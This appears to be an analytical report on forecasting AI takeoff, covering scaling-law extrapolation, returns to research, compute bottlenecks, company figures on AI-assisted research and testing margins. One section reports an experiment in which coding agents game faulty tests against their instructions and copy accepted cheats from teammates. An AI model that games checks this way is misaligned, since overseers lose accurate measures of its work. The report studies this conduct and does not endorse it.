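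For the coding forecast, OpenAI extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate instead of the pass rate. This helps because, in the example with 30 steps, the logarithm of the success rate is 30 times the logarithm of the accuracy per step, so a sudden rise in success becomes a smooth curve.

The method needs a pass rate above zero, because zero has no logarithm, so OpenAI used only problems that every small model could solve at least once in many attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. The thousandfold extrapolation therefore applies to abilities that small models already have to a slight degree. Problems that require an ability they lack completely would have been left out.

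Even a clear trend can lead to a wrong prediction about later models. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models did worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict abilities that small models did not yet show. They fine-tuned the small models, giving them extra training on the task itself. This lowered the threshold of model strength at which the ability appeared, and more fine-tuning examples lowered it further. To forecast when models would acquire the ability without fine-tuning, the researchers measured the threshold with different numbers of examples, fitted a curve, and extended it to the few examples that a model normally sees in its prompt.

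Snell and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks, using a model with 3 billion weights to make the forecasts and models with 7 and 13 billion to check them. All four forecasts were close to the true thresholds. They then repeated the forecasts using only earlier, weaker versions of the small model, to see how far ahead the method worked. The furthest successful forecasts were ahead by a factor of 4.3 in compute on MMLU, 3.9 on grade-school mathematics, 2.3 on judging whether sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 on common-sense questions. They say this falls far short of the factor of 1,000 for GPT-4.

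These conditions were also favorable. The researchers already knew that larger models had the four abilities, and they had a ready set of fine-tuning examples for each. They tried one harder case, a set of programming problems on which every Llama 2 model scored near zero. They predicted that the ability to solve them would appear in a Llama 2 model with about 325 billion weights, most likely between 250 and 500 billion. The largest real Llama 2 model has 70 billion, so they could not check the prediction. For open-ended research, it is unclear what the fine-tuning examples would be.

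A lead of this size may not give much warning. If compute and better algorithms together raised effective training compute tenfold per year, a factor of 4 would give about seven months of warning, and a factor of 2 would give less than four months. If a takeoff compressed ten years of that growth into one, the warning would fall to about three weeks for a factor of 4 and about eleven days for a factor of 2.

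### When predictions of test scores fail

Researchers can predict loss much more reliably than scores on particular tasks. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) finds that the average score over many tasks is predictable from loss, but leaves forecasts for single tasks to later work. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined 46 tasks from that study individually and found that only 18 (39 percent) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell.

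Breakthroughs, in which scores stay flat and then climb steeply, were only one of five kinds of failure among the other 28 tasks. In the other four, larger models did worse, scores rose and then fell, scores were too noisy, or scores showed no trend. The result therefore does not mean that 61 percent of abilities appear suddenly, though it does mean that a smooth average can hide very uneven progress. For example, a combined index of AI ability could stay on trend while the one ability that had been holding back automated research improved abruptly.

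The trend for a single task can also depend on how researchers run the test. On a set of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in one group's experiments but improved steadily in another's. The two groups used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer choices. On a reading test called BoolQ, the second group saw no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. Whether or not testers find a jump, they should therefore repeat the test with a different format and a wider range of models before drawing conclusions.

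Poor tuning can also hide a trend. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for the usual smooth relationship between size and loss in models with only 4 to 34 million weights. They could not see it when they tried 4 combinations of training settings at each size. It was visible with 64 combinations, and with 256 it gave accurate predictions for models of up to 268 million weights, about eight times the size of the largest model used to fit it.

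Small models need this much tuning because few settings work well for them. In the same study, about 8 percent of randomly chosen settings came close to the best possible loss for models with 4 million weights, compared with 28 percent for models with 134 million. Lourie and colleagues still warn that extrapolation compounds small errors, so they recommend small experiments more for understanding how a method behaves than for making exact forecasts.

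Training after pretraining is another source of error. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reviews recent work which found that this later training often brings out abilities the model already had, so models with similar training compute can differ widely in ability.

| Forecast or study | Distance from the small models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's loss | At least 10,000 times the compute | Accurate |
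| GPT-4's coding results | At least 1,000 times the compute | Accurate for most groups of problems, with the 15 hardest left out |
| Thresholds in Snell and colleagues | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute | Close on 4 of 4 tasks |
| Loss in Lourie and colleagues (2026) | 8 times the size | Accurate after trying 256 settings at each size |
| Task scores in Lourie and colleagues (2025) | None: a check for smooth trends | 18 of 46 tasks had one |

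The longest successful extrapolations are of loss, which is a poor guide to what a model will be able to do, and of performance on tasks that small models could already sometimes solve. When small models show no visible trace of an ability, published predictions extend only to models of about four times the scale. The gap between what a sandbox with a few chips can train and a company's largest models is much larger than that.

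### Behavior that spreads between agents

A company with thousands of research agents could also see changes that no test of a single agent would reveal. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied one such change in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests and to report a task that could not be done. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

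Only 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. In teams, agents could open a file with their teammates' earlier work. When the file included a cheat labeled "accepted", 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat still cheated.

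Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where each saw the work of six neighbors. Vaid set one agent in each network to cheat in every round. On the first problem, the share of other agents who cheated rose from 11 percent in the round after that agent first cheated to 30 percent three rounds later. In a separate experiment, when agents in teams of 256 had no earlier work to look at, only 2 of 159 cheated. A tester who knew only that figure would have badly underestimated how much agents cheated in the networks.

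Some of the team effect came from the team instructions, which included a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. The effect also depended on the model and the problem. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 was shown the same accepted cheats but never copied them, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times. On the second problem in the networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

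In many of the experiments, the "teammate" was just a file that Vaid had prepared, so testers may not need thousands of agents to find this kind of weakness. A test in an empty sandbox would miss it, but testers can show a single agent a record of other agents' work, including some bad work that the system accepted, and see what the agent does.

The agents' weights stayed fixed during these experiments, so none of the agents became more capable, and the results give no evidence of how fast AI can improve itself. They do affect how much we can trust measurements of a large automated research effort. If agents copy each other's tricks for passing automatic checks, scores could rise quickly with little real progress.

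### Groups that improve over generations

Groups can also gain abilities that their members lack. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, He, Cai and colleagues (2026) had groups of four agents solve problems together, then trained the model behind them on the work that passed an automatic check. The improved agents produced the training data for the next generation. A new generation replaced the old one only if it did better on problems that no earlier round had used.

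With a 9-billion-parameter model, this worked for four to six generations on three kinds of task. On planning problems, the group's success rate rose from 61 to 95 percent. The gains on fresh problems shrank from 29.5 percentage points to 8.0, 2.4 and 2.1 over the first four generations, as the scores neared their limit. Part of the improvement may have come from shorter thinking, because the share of responses that hit the length limit fell from 60 to 27 percent. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, the score rose from 0 to about 4.5 out of 25. A comparison group that kept training on the games of one fixed generation stopped improving near 2.9, so the feedback contributed in this case.

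On a third task, each agent held only some of the facts needed for a decision. The group's accuracy rose from 51 to 89 percent over five generations, while an agent working alone stayed below 18 percent. A test of single agents would have shown almost no progress, but the researchers designed this task so that a lone agent lacked the necessary facts. On the planning problems, single agents improved along with the group, so testing them alone would have shown the improvement.

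More agents do not automatically make a group smarter. He and colleagues compared groups of agents working together with independent agents that used the same total computing and then took a majority vote. They tested three existing ways of organizing agents on six benchmarks, and none beat the vote when every agent had all the information. Groups did better when they had to combine different facts or divide up a large amount of reading. Real research requires both, so a company's agents might benefit from working together in ways that a small, self-contained problem would not reveal.

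One of the experiments also produced a jump. Each agent could read only one message but could give its reading allowance to another agent, so one agent could collect enough allowances to become a hub that could read every message. With the three smaller or sparser Qwen models, agents transferred their allowance in at most 2.4 percent of runs, and no hubs formed. With the 27-billion-weight model, agents made transfers in 61 percent of runs, and hubs formed in about a third. Allowing transfers raised this model's accuracy by 18 points.

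Nothing in the smaller models' behavior suggested that the 27-billion-weight model would form hubs. But that model was also a newer release, so its training may matter more than its size. A much larger OpenAI model formed hubs in fewer than 5 percent of runs. Forming hubs made the group better at sharing facts, which is far from making AI research accelerate.

### How often technologies have jumped

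Even if small tests cannot rule out a jump, we can look at how common jumps have been. The research group AI Impacts searched the history of technology and found ten events that clearly put some measure of progress more than a century ahead of its earlier trend, along with 53 smaller or less certain cases. The ten include the first nuclear weapons and the *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858 that was far larger than any before it.

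These counts show that large jumps happen, but they do not give a probability for AI. The researchers looked for cases that seemed likely to be jumps, so the list is not a random sample. Whether a technology counts as a jump also depends on the measure, as in the debate over emergent abilities. Nuclear weapons released far more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy per dollar. The comparison is also limited because none of these technologies could do research on its own successor, as AI might.

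People with a good theory can expect a jump in a historical trend, as physicists who understood chain reactions expected the atomic bomb. AI has no comparable theory, which is partly why the jumps in ability that Wei and colleagues describe surprised people.

Ho and colleagues found a break in the trend on their combined scale of 38 benchmarks. The best models' rate of improvement nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units of ability per year. A forecast made that September from the earlier trend would have been slightly too low for the following year, probably because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But the break came several months before those models. The method also detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time in simulated data that had none, so the timing of the break, and perhaps the break itself, could be due to chance.

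## Measurements from AI companies and from past progress

Researchers can check small tests against two kinds of full-scale data: the historical record of how much research effort each gain in AI has taken, and the figures AI companies have begun to publish about their own research. Both cover the large models, competition for chips and long projects that sandboxes leave out, though neither comes from a controlled experiment.

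### Returns to research in the historical record

A software intelligence explosion requires the returns to research, r, to be above 1. During steady growth, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, did this calculation for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. They used continuous growth rates, where a rate of 1.1 means growing by a factor of e^1.1, or about 3, in a year. They estimated rates of 1.1 for algorithmic efficiency, 1.3 for OpenAI's compute (3.7-fold a year) and 0.85 for its staff (2.3-fold a year).

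To combine compute and staff into one measure of effort, they weighted each by its share of research spending. If a company spends its money efficiently, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which effort rises when that input rises by one percent. They guessed that compute made up about 67 percent of the spending, so

growth of effort = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

r = 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96

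An r of 0.96 is just below the threshold. But most of the growth in effort came from new chips, and a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without them. If only the number of AI researchers grows, effort grows only as that number to the power of 0.33, and the effective value of r falls to 0.33 × 0.96, or about 0.3. Each doubling of software would then take more than four times as long as the one before, and the feedback would die out almost immediately.

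The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve, which is hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. The next table shows the same calculation with these estimates.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r | r with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest models) | 0.80 | 0.26 |
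| 3-fold (pretraining) | 0.96 | 0.3 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of training) | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| 10-fold (all stages of training) | 2.0 | 0.66 |

Estimates of r range from well below 1 to well above it. With compute held constant, r is below 1 in every row, but only because the formula assumes that a given percentage increase in labor always makes up for a fixed, smaller percentage decrease in compute.

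The Epoch researchers also measured effort by the number of papers published in a field. This gave central estimates above 1 for image recognition, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models, all with wide margins of error. Cutting these estimates by two thirds to account for fixed compute would put all three below 1.

In Forethought's paper, Eth and Davidson started from Epoch's earlier estimates of r. The central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.6 for data efficiency in reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson thought these figures left out progress from better post-training and harnesses, and progress from entirely new abilities. Each might double r, so they guessed that the current value of r was between 1 and 4. For a fixed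 stock of chips, they lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2.

Eth and Davidson cut r in half to account for a fixed supply of chips, while the Epoch formula cuts it by two thirds. Eth and Davidson expected AI researchers to get more out of each experiment by catching bugs before a run, stopping failed runs early, and working on harnesses and prompts, which take little compute to test.

### Why better records may not settle r

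The measures of effort leave out the work behind ideas that come from elsewhere. Transformers, for example, rely on shortcuts between layers that came from image recognition. A count of language papers omits the work that developed these shortcuts, and a count of OpenAI's staff and chips omits the academic research the company has used. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than company staff and compute, so including them would lower the measured growth of effort and raise r.

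For the output side of the fraction, researchers have an average growth rate for efficiency but little information about how that rate changed from year to year. Reasoning models may have sped it up. Efficiency is also a proxy for capability, which is what people care about. Capability has probably grown more slowly than efficiency, so using it to measure output would lower r.

These problems bias estimates of r in opposite directions, and nobody knows by how much. The historical record therefore cannot show whether r is above or below 1, but it rules out some extreme readings of small tests. Decades of work on other algorithms suggest that a doubling of AI research effort does not bring many doublings of efficiency, even if an agent made one program a hundred times faster in a day.

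### Whether more thinking can replace chips

How much fixed compute reduces r depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, a growing number of AI researchers can keep making up for a shortage of chips, and the full value of r applies. If it is exactly 1, r falls by two thirds. If it is below 1, the supply of chips caps research effort however many researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which few people expect.

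Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this number from the spending decisions of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that decade, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, compute and researchers can probably replace each other fairly easily.

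As compute became cheaper relative to wages, AI companies bought far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which means that a one percent fall in the relative price went along with a rise of about 2.6 percent in compute per employee. By this measure, a shortage of chips would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption and counted experiments on near-frontier models instead of raw compute. Researchers may need to test their ideas on models close in size to the largest ones, and those models grew enormously over the same decade. If the price of compute halves while the largest training run becomes ten times as big, a near-frontier experiment costs five times as much as before. With this change, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from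 zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

So the same data support opposite conclusions, depending on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. The data are also limited to 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu estimated many of the wages from job postings and similar sources, and their staff counts include people who do no research.

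The figures for research compute are the weakest part. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training each year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate mentioned earlier, that experiments made up 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute that year, implies that OpenAI used nine times as much for research as for training. The second result is especially vulnerable, because a constant ratio means that the number of frontier-sized experiments each company had enough compute to run never changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the result badly wrong.

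The scaling experiments described earlier bear directly on this disagreement, because researchers can learn more from the same chips when small runs predict the results of large ones. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this advantage does not change the condition for an explosion if it stays fixed. But it might grow, because AIs doing research could become better than people at drawing conclusions from small runs. Sandboxes could provide evidence on whether this happens, even though they can't reproduce the shortage of chips.

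### What Anthropic reports

Since mid-2026, AI companies have published much more about how they use AI in their own research. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before the company released its coding agent in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

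The company says that eight times almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One reason is that people use AI to produce code they would never have bothered to write themselves. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, guessed in 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of the code. More code also creates more work elsewhere. At Anthropic, review became a bottleneck because people could no longer review changes as quickly as Claude wrote them.

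In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 of its researchers about Claude Mythos Preview, its best model at the time. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

People often misjudge how much AI helps them. METR tested this in 2025 with experienced open-source developers, and Cunningham and colleagues report that AI reduced the developers' productivity. The tools have improved a great deal since then. In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. But these are also self-estimates, so they cannot show whether people now judge the effect better.

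By August 2026, Anthropic believed that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The company's figures therefore get smaller as the measurement gets closer to research progress as a whole:

| What Anthropic measured | Gain |
|---|---|
| Speed of a small training program after Claude rewrote it (April 2026) | About 52 times |
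| Code added per engineer per day (second quarter of 2026, compared with 2024) | 8 times |
| Researchers' estimates of their own output (March 2026) | About 4 times |
| Overall speed of AI research (August 2026) | Less than 2 times |

The first row shows the standard exercise described at the start. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the same program four times as fast, and Claude Opus 4 averaged only a threefold speedup in May 2025. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and that real training has not sped up nearly this much. The exercise is still useful for comparing models, but using it to estimate how much Anthropic's research had sped up would have given an answer off by a factor of more than 25.

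Nobody knows the exact relationship between the last two rows. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed. The post calls this hard to believe and guesses that progress would double once AI made researchers work about five times as fast. On that view, a true fourfold gain would already have brought Anthropic close to a doubling, so the post doubts the fourfold figure. Two people could therefore accept the same productivity measurement and reach very different conclusions about takeoff.

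Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes regular reporting of measures that include the share of research and development done by AI. Using Slack messages and other work records, the company rated its own work on a scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic describes as the level where AI "leads" the work, it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

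Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at level 3 or 4, and none was at level 5. About 30,000 agents did research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

These shares are hard to convert into a research speedup. If the 26 percent took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast, but AI also speeds up the work that it does not lead. The sudden rise from 1 to 26 percent may come partly from the rating scale. If supervision falls gradually across many similar tasks, they can all cross from level 3 to level 4 within a few months, much as steady improvement can look like a jump under all-or-nothing scoring.

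### What OpenAI reports

OpenAI tracks how often its agents finish real research tasks without help. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

Agents' success rates varied widely by type of work. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 percent of those that involved launching one, and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. In broader categories, the rate was 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

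Researchers change which tasks they give agents as models improve, so the tasks in March and October were not the same, and OpenAI warns that this affects the figures. The figures understate the true improvement if researchers began to trust agents with harder problems, and overstate it if they learned which problems agents are good at. A benchmark with fixed tasks avoids this problem, which is one advantage of small tests over company data.

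OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's staff in one question and 30 percent of its compute in another.

These answers give a rough estimate of the agents' effect on research. If 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 without them, the agents multiply the value of labor by about 1.7. Labor counts for a third in the spending weights used to estimate r, so total research effort rises by only 18 percent. The answer about compute implies a rise of about 27 percent. Both estimates rest on guesses about a hypothetical trade, and the weights may be wrong, but they fit better with Anthropic's "not yet twice as fast" than with a fourfold gain.

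### Shorter tasks than the benchmarks suggest

OpenAI's success rates are much lower than METR's benchmark would suggest. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time on METR software tasks of roughly 12 hours, and Anthropic cites METR's finding that Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours. Both models date from the first half of 2026. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed more often than they succeeded on real tasks of two to four hours.

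Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this gap is growing. He compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with forecasts that extend METR's trend. From June to October, the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete with an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. He attributes the difference partly to the clean, easily graded tasks in benchmarks.

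At lower success rates, OpenAI's progress looks faster. Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October (35 percent) than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March (23 percent), so the length of task they could complete at a success rate in that range more than doubled in seven months. That is not obviously slower than progress on METR's benchmark, where Anthropic puts the recent doubling time at about four months. The two results are compatible if agents are quickly becoming able to finish long tasks occasionally but are becoming reliable more slowly.

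A loop with no people in it depends heavily on reliability, as in the 30-step example. A benchmark score based on a 50 percent success rate may therefore be a better measure of how useful a model is to a supervised team than of how soon it could work alone.

### From faster research to self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues combine the historical estimates with Anthropic's figures to check whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Ho and colleagues built from many benchmarks. One point on the index is roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

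On this index, multiplying training compute by e, or about 2.7, adds 6.5 points. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, each point requires efficiency to rise by about 1/6.5, or 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues take r to be 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. So 15 percent more research effort eventually produces 15 percent more efficiency, which is enough for one more point. The loop can therefore sustain an acceleration if each new point raises research effort by more than 15 percent.

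To estimate the actual effect, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that the older model did not speed up engineers and that the newer one makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. This is below the threshold, so they conclude that AI progress is probably not accelerating by itself yet.

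They describe the calculation as very rough, and modest changes to the inputs can reverse the result:

| Change to the calculation | Gain in research per point | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 15% |
| Researchers are twice as productive instead of four times | 4% | 15% |
| Labor makes up only a third of research effort | 3% | 15% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 9% | 7% |

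The corrections in the second and third rows weaken the loop. They are also the more likely ones, since Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably an overestimate and note that labor is only part of research. The fourth row uses the highest estimate of algorithmic progress listed above, which would put the loop over the threshold. Faster growth in research effort would weaken the loop. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation leaves this out because nobody outside the company knows the starting share.

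The 9 percent also combines figures for two different models, the fourfold estimate for Mythos Preview and the 16-point lead of Opus 4.8.

The gain per point may also be rising, which an average would not show. Suppose the first 8 of the 16 points made researchers 1.5 times as productive and the next 8 multiplied that by 2.7. The total would still be about fourfold, but the gain per point would rise from 5 percent to about 13 percent, close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. They do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

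For the same reason, a safe margin today would be limited reassurance. If the gain per point rose by one percentage point with each new point of ability, it would go from 9 to 15 percent after six points. The best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's own version of the index, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. At that pace, six points would take less than five months. Nobody has measured how fast the gain per point is rising, so this only illustrates how quickly the conclusion could change.

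### Where company data and small tests agree

Both kinds of evidence suggest that AI is much better at carrying out research than at deciding what to do. OpenAI's researchers credited people with most of the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and those working on post-training and safety credited people with all of them. Some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas together with the company's coding agent, and one said the agent had supplied key insights. Outside evidence from the shadow evaluations and the tests of research taste shows the same weakness.

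Anthropic has some evidence that models' judgment is improving. It collected 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher was about to take a wrong turn, and asked models what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session turned out, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51 percent of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

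Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly, so this result does not show that the model has better judgment than they do. On another 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. But the models were compared on the same moments, so the selection is less likely to explain the rise from 51 to 64 percent. That rise also suggests that today's results on research taste may soon be out of date.

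Another point of agreement is that high benchmark scores do not guarantee good work. A November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* tested six models on tasks that Epoch's staff do. None of the six, which included the top two models on Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Where they clash

Small tests and company data differ most on optimizing code. In Anthropic's exercise, Claude is far better than a skilled person at speeding up a training program. At OpenAI, writing code for running finished models was among the tasks at which agents succeeded least often, although much of that work also aims at speed. This is probably because the exercise uses one small program with a fixed test of correctness, while a company's code has to work with many other systems that people keep changing. If so, AI's advantage in the exercise could disappear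 in the kind of work that growth models predict it will automate first.

They also differ in how gains develop over time. Most of the self-improvement loops made one large gain and then leveled off, but the share of work that agents can do at Anthropic and OpenAI has kept rising throughout 2026. We would expect this if the model is the main limit, because the loops kept the same model while the companies replaced theirs every few months. It supports the earlier suspicion that flat curves from experiments on harnesses are weak evidence about a process that also trains new models.

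But the companies' curves do not show a self-sustaining loop either, because their outside inputs were growing too. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the company says the increase coincided with both wider use of its coding agent and a larger supply of compute. Agents may therefore not account for the whole increase.

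Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's total AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If a company's research compute grows at that rate and counts for two thirds of research effort, as in the estimate of r, effort more than doubles each year with no new staff and no help from AI. To detect an additional 20 percent contribution from agents, an outsider would need to know the company's compute and staff far more precisely than anyone has reported them.

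### An acceleration at full scale

The same difficulty affects the most direct full-scale evidence so far, which concerns the models themselves. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss on held-out text. Loss fell much more steeply in 2026 than before. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*, the company attributes the steeper decline mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation, though it also says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

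This record includes everything that a small test leaves out, but it has its own weaknesses. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the record shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's progress between them came mostly from post-training and reasoning, which pretraining loss does not measure. Scores also depend on the test data and on how a model divides text into pieces, so a change in either could look like progress. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it used only a small amount of test data.

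Pachocki also described a jump in the models' abilities. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year. After it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, compared with about 0.91 for GPT-4, the new model began answering long-standing questions one after another. He said it had not been obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He thinks AI research could go the same way, with a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. If he is right, the company's own full-scale measurements would have shown the loss falling steadily without showing that the burst was coming.

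## How often to test, with what margin, and what to watch

If AI research speeds up as abruptly as Pachocki thinks it might, even an accurate test could come too late to be a useful warning. A result describes a model on the day of the test. The company then needs time to analyze the result, choose a response and carry it out, and how much changes in the meantime depends on the kind of takeoff.

Suppose ability doubles every four months. A company tests its best system every three months, takes a month to run and analyze the tests, and needs another month to put new protections in place. If the system becomes dangerous the day after a test, the protections arrive about five months later. In that time, ability grows by a factor of 2^(5/4), or about 2.4. If AI's help with research makes progress three times as fast, ability doubles about every 40 days and grows by a factor of 2^(15/4), or about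 13, in the same five months.

The company can allow for this delay by acting while its models are still well below the dangerous level. A fourfold safety margin means acting at a quarter of that level, and the next table shows how long that margin lasts.

| Speed of progress | Doubling time | Growth in five months | How long a fourfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 months | 2.4-fold | 8 months |
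| Twice as fast | 2 months | 5.7-fold | 4 months |
| Three times as fast | 40 days | 13-fold | 80 days |
| Ten times as fast | 12 days | about 5,800-fold | 24 days |

At the normal speed, the company needs a 2.4-fold margin, so a fourfold margin is comfortable. Tripling the speed cubes the margin needed, to 13-fold. With only a fourfold margin, the system could then be more than three times past the dangerous level before the company acted.

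The margin also has to cover measurement error. For Claude Opus 4.6, the upper end of METR's confidence interval for task length was 5.5 times the central estimate. To be safe if the true value were at the upper end, a company would need a margin of 5.5 × 2.4, or about 13, even with no acceleration.

### Four kinds of takeoff

In a smooth, slow takeoff, testing on a fixed schedule works well. If ability has to rise a thousandfold and doubles every four months, the takeoff lasts more than three years, and quarterly tests produce about 13 results. Testers can fit a trend to these results, which makes the error in any single one matter less. But they can't use the trend to decide at what level to act, because scores could pass the dangerous level without any unusual change in the data.

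Testing on a fixed schedule does not work for a smooth, fast takeoff. Suppose the first doubling of ability takes four months and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. Ability then grows about 2.5-fold in the first five months, 4.3-fold in the next five and 75-fold in the five after that. Growth in the first period looks almost the same as steady doubling every four months.

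It would help to test each time the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency doubles, because the tests would get closer together as progress sped up. But people still have to analyze each result and respond. If that takes a month, a fourfold margin stops being enough after about a year, when ability starts to double in less than a month. After that, the company can't keep up by testing more often and has to slow the research down.

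More frequent tests also do little to predict a jump from removing a bottleneck. In the earlier example, AI did 90 percent of the research a hundred times as fast as people, which made research as a whole about nine times as fast. If a new model also does the last tenth at that speed, research becomes 100 times as fast, about 11 times its previous pace. Ability that had been doubling every four months would then double every 11 days, unless chips or training time became the new limit.

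Here the company should test the steps that people still do with each new model or training method before it hands them over. It can estimate the size of the jump in advance from how much of a project's time these steps take, but it cannot know when the jump will come. The estimate will also be wrong if the list of steps is wrong.

Toner and colleagues describe the work as a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, followed by running experiments, having ideas, and finally strategy and leadership. They warn that there may be little data on the upper rungs until shortly before full automation. To partly make up for this, they suggest measuring how long AI takes to get from one rung to the next. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs when they wrote, but the shadow evaluations and the tests of research taste have since begun to fill that gap.

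If Byrnes is right that superintelligence will come from a new kind of AI, no schedule for testing language models will help. A useful rule would require testing any system trained with an unfamiliar learning algorithm, even if it looked unimpressive.

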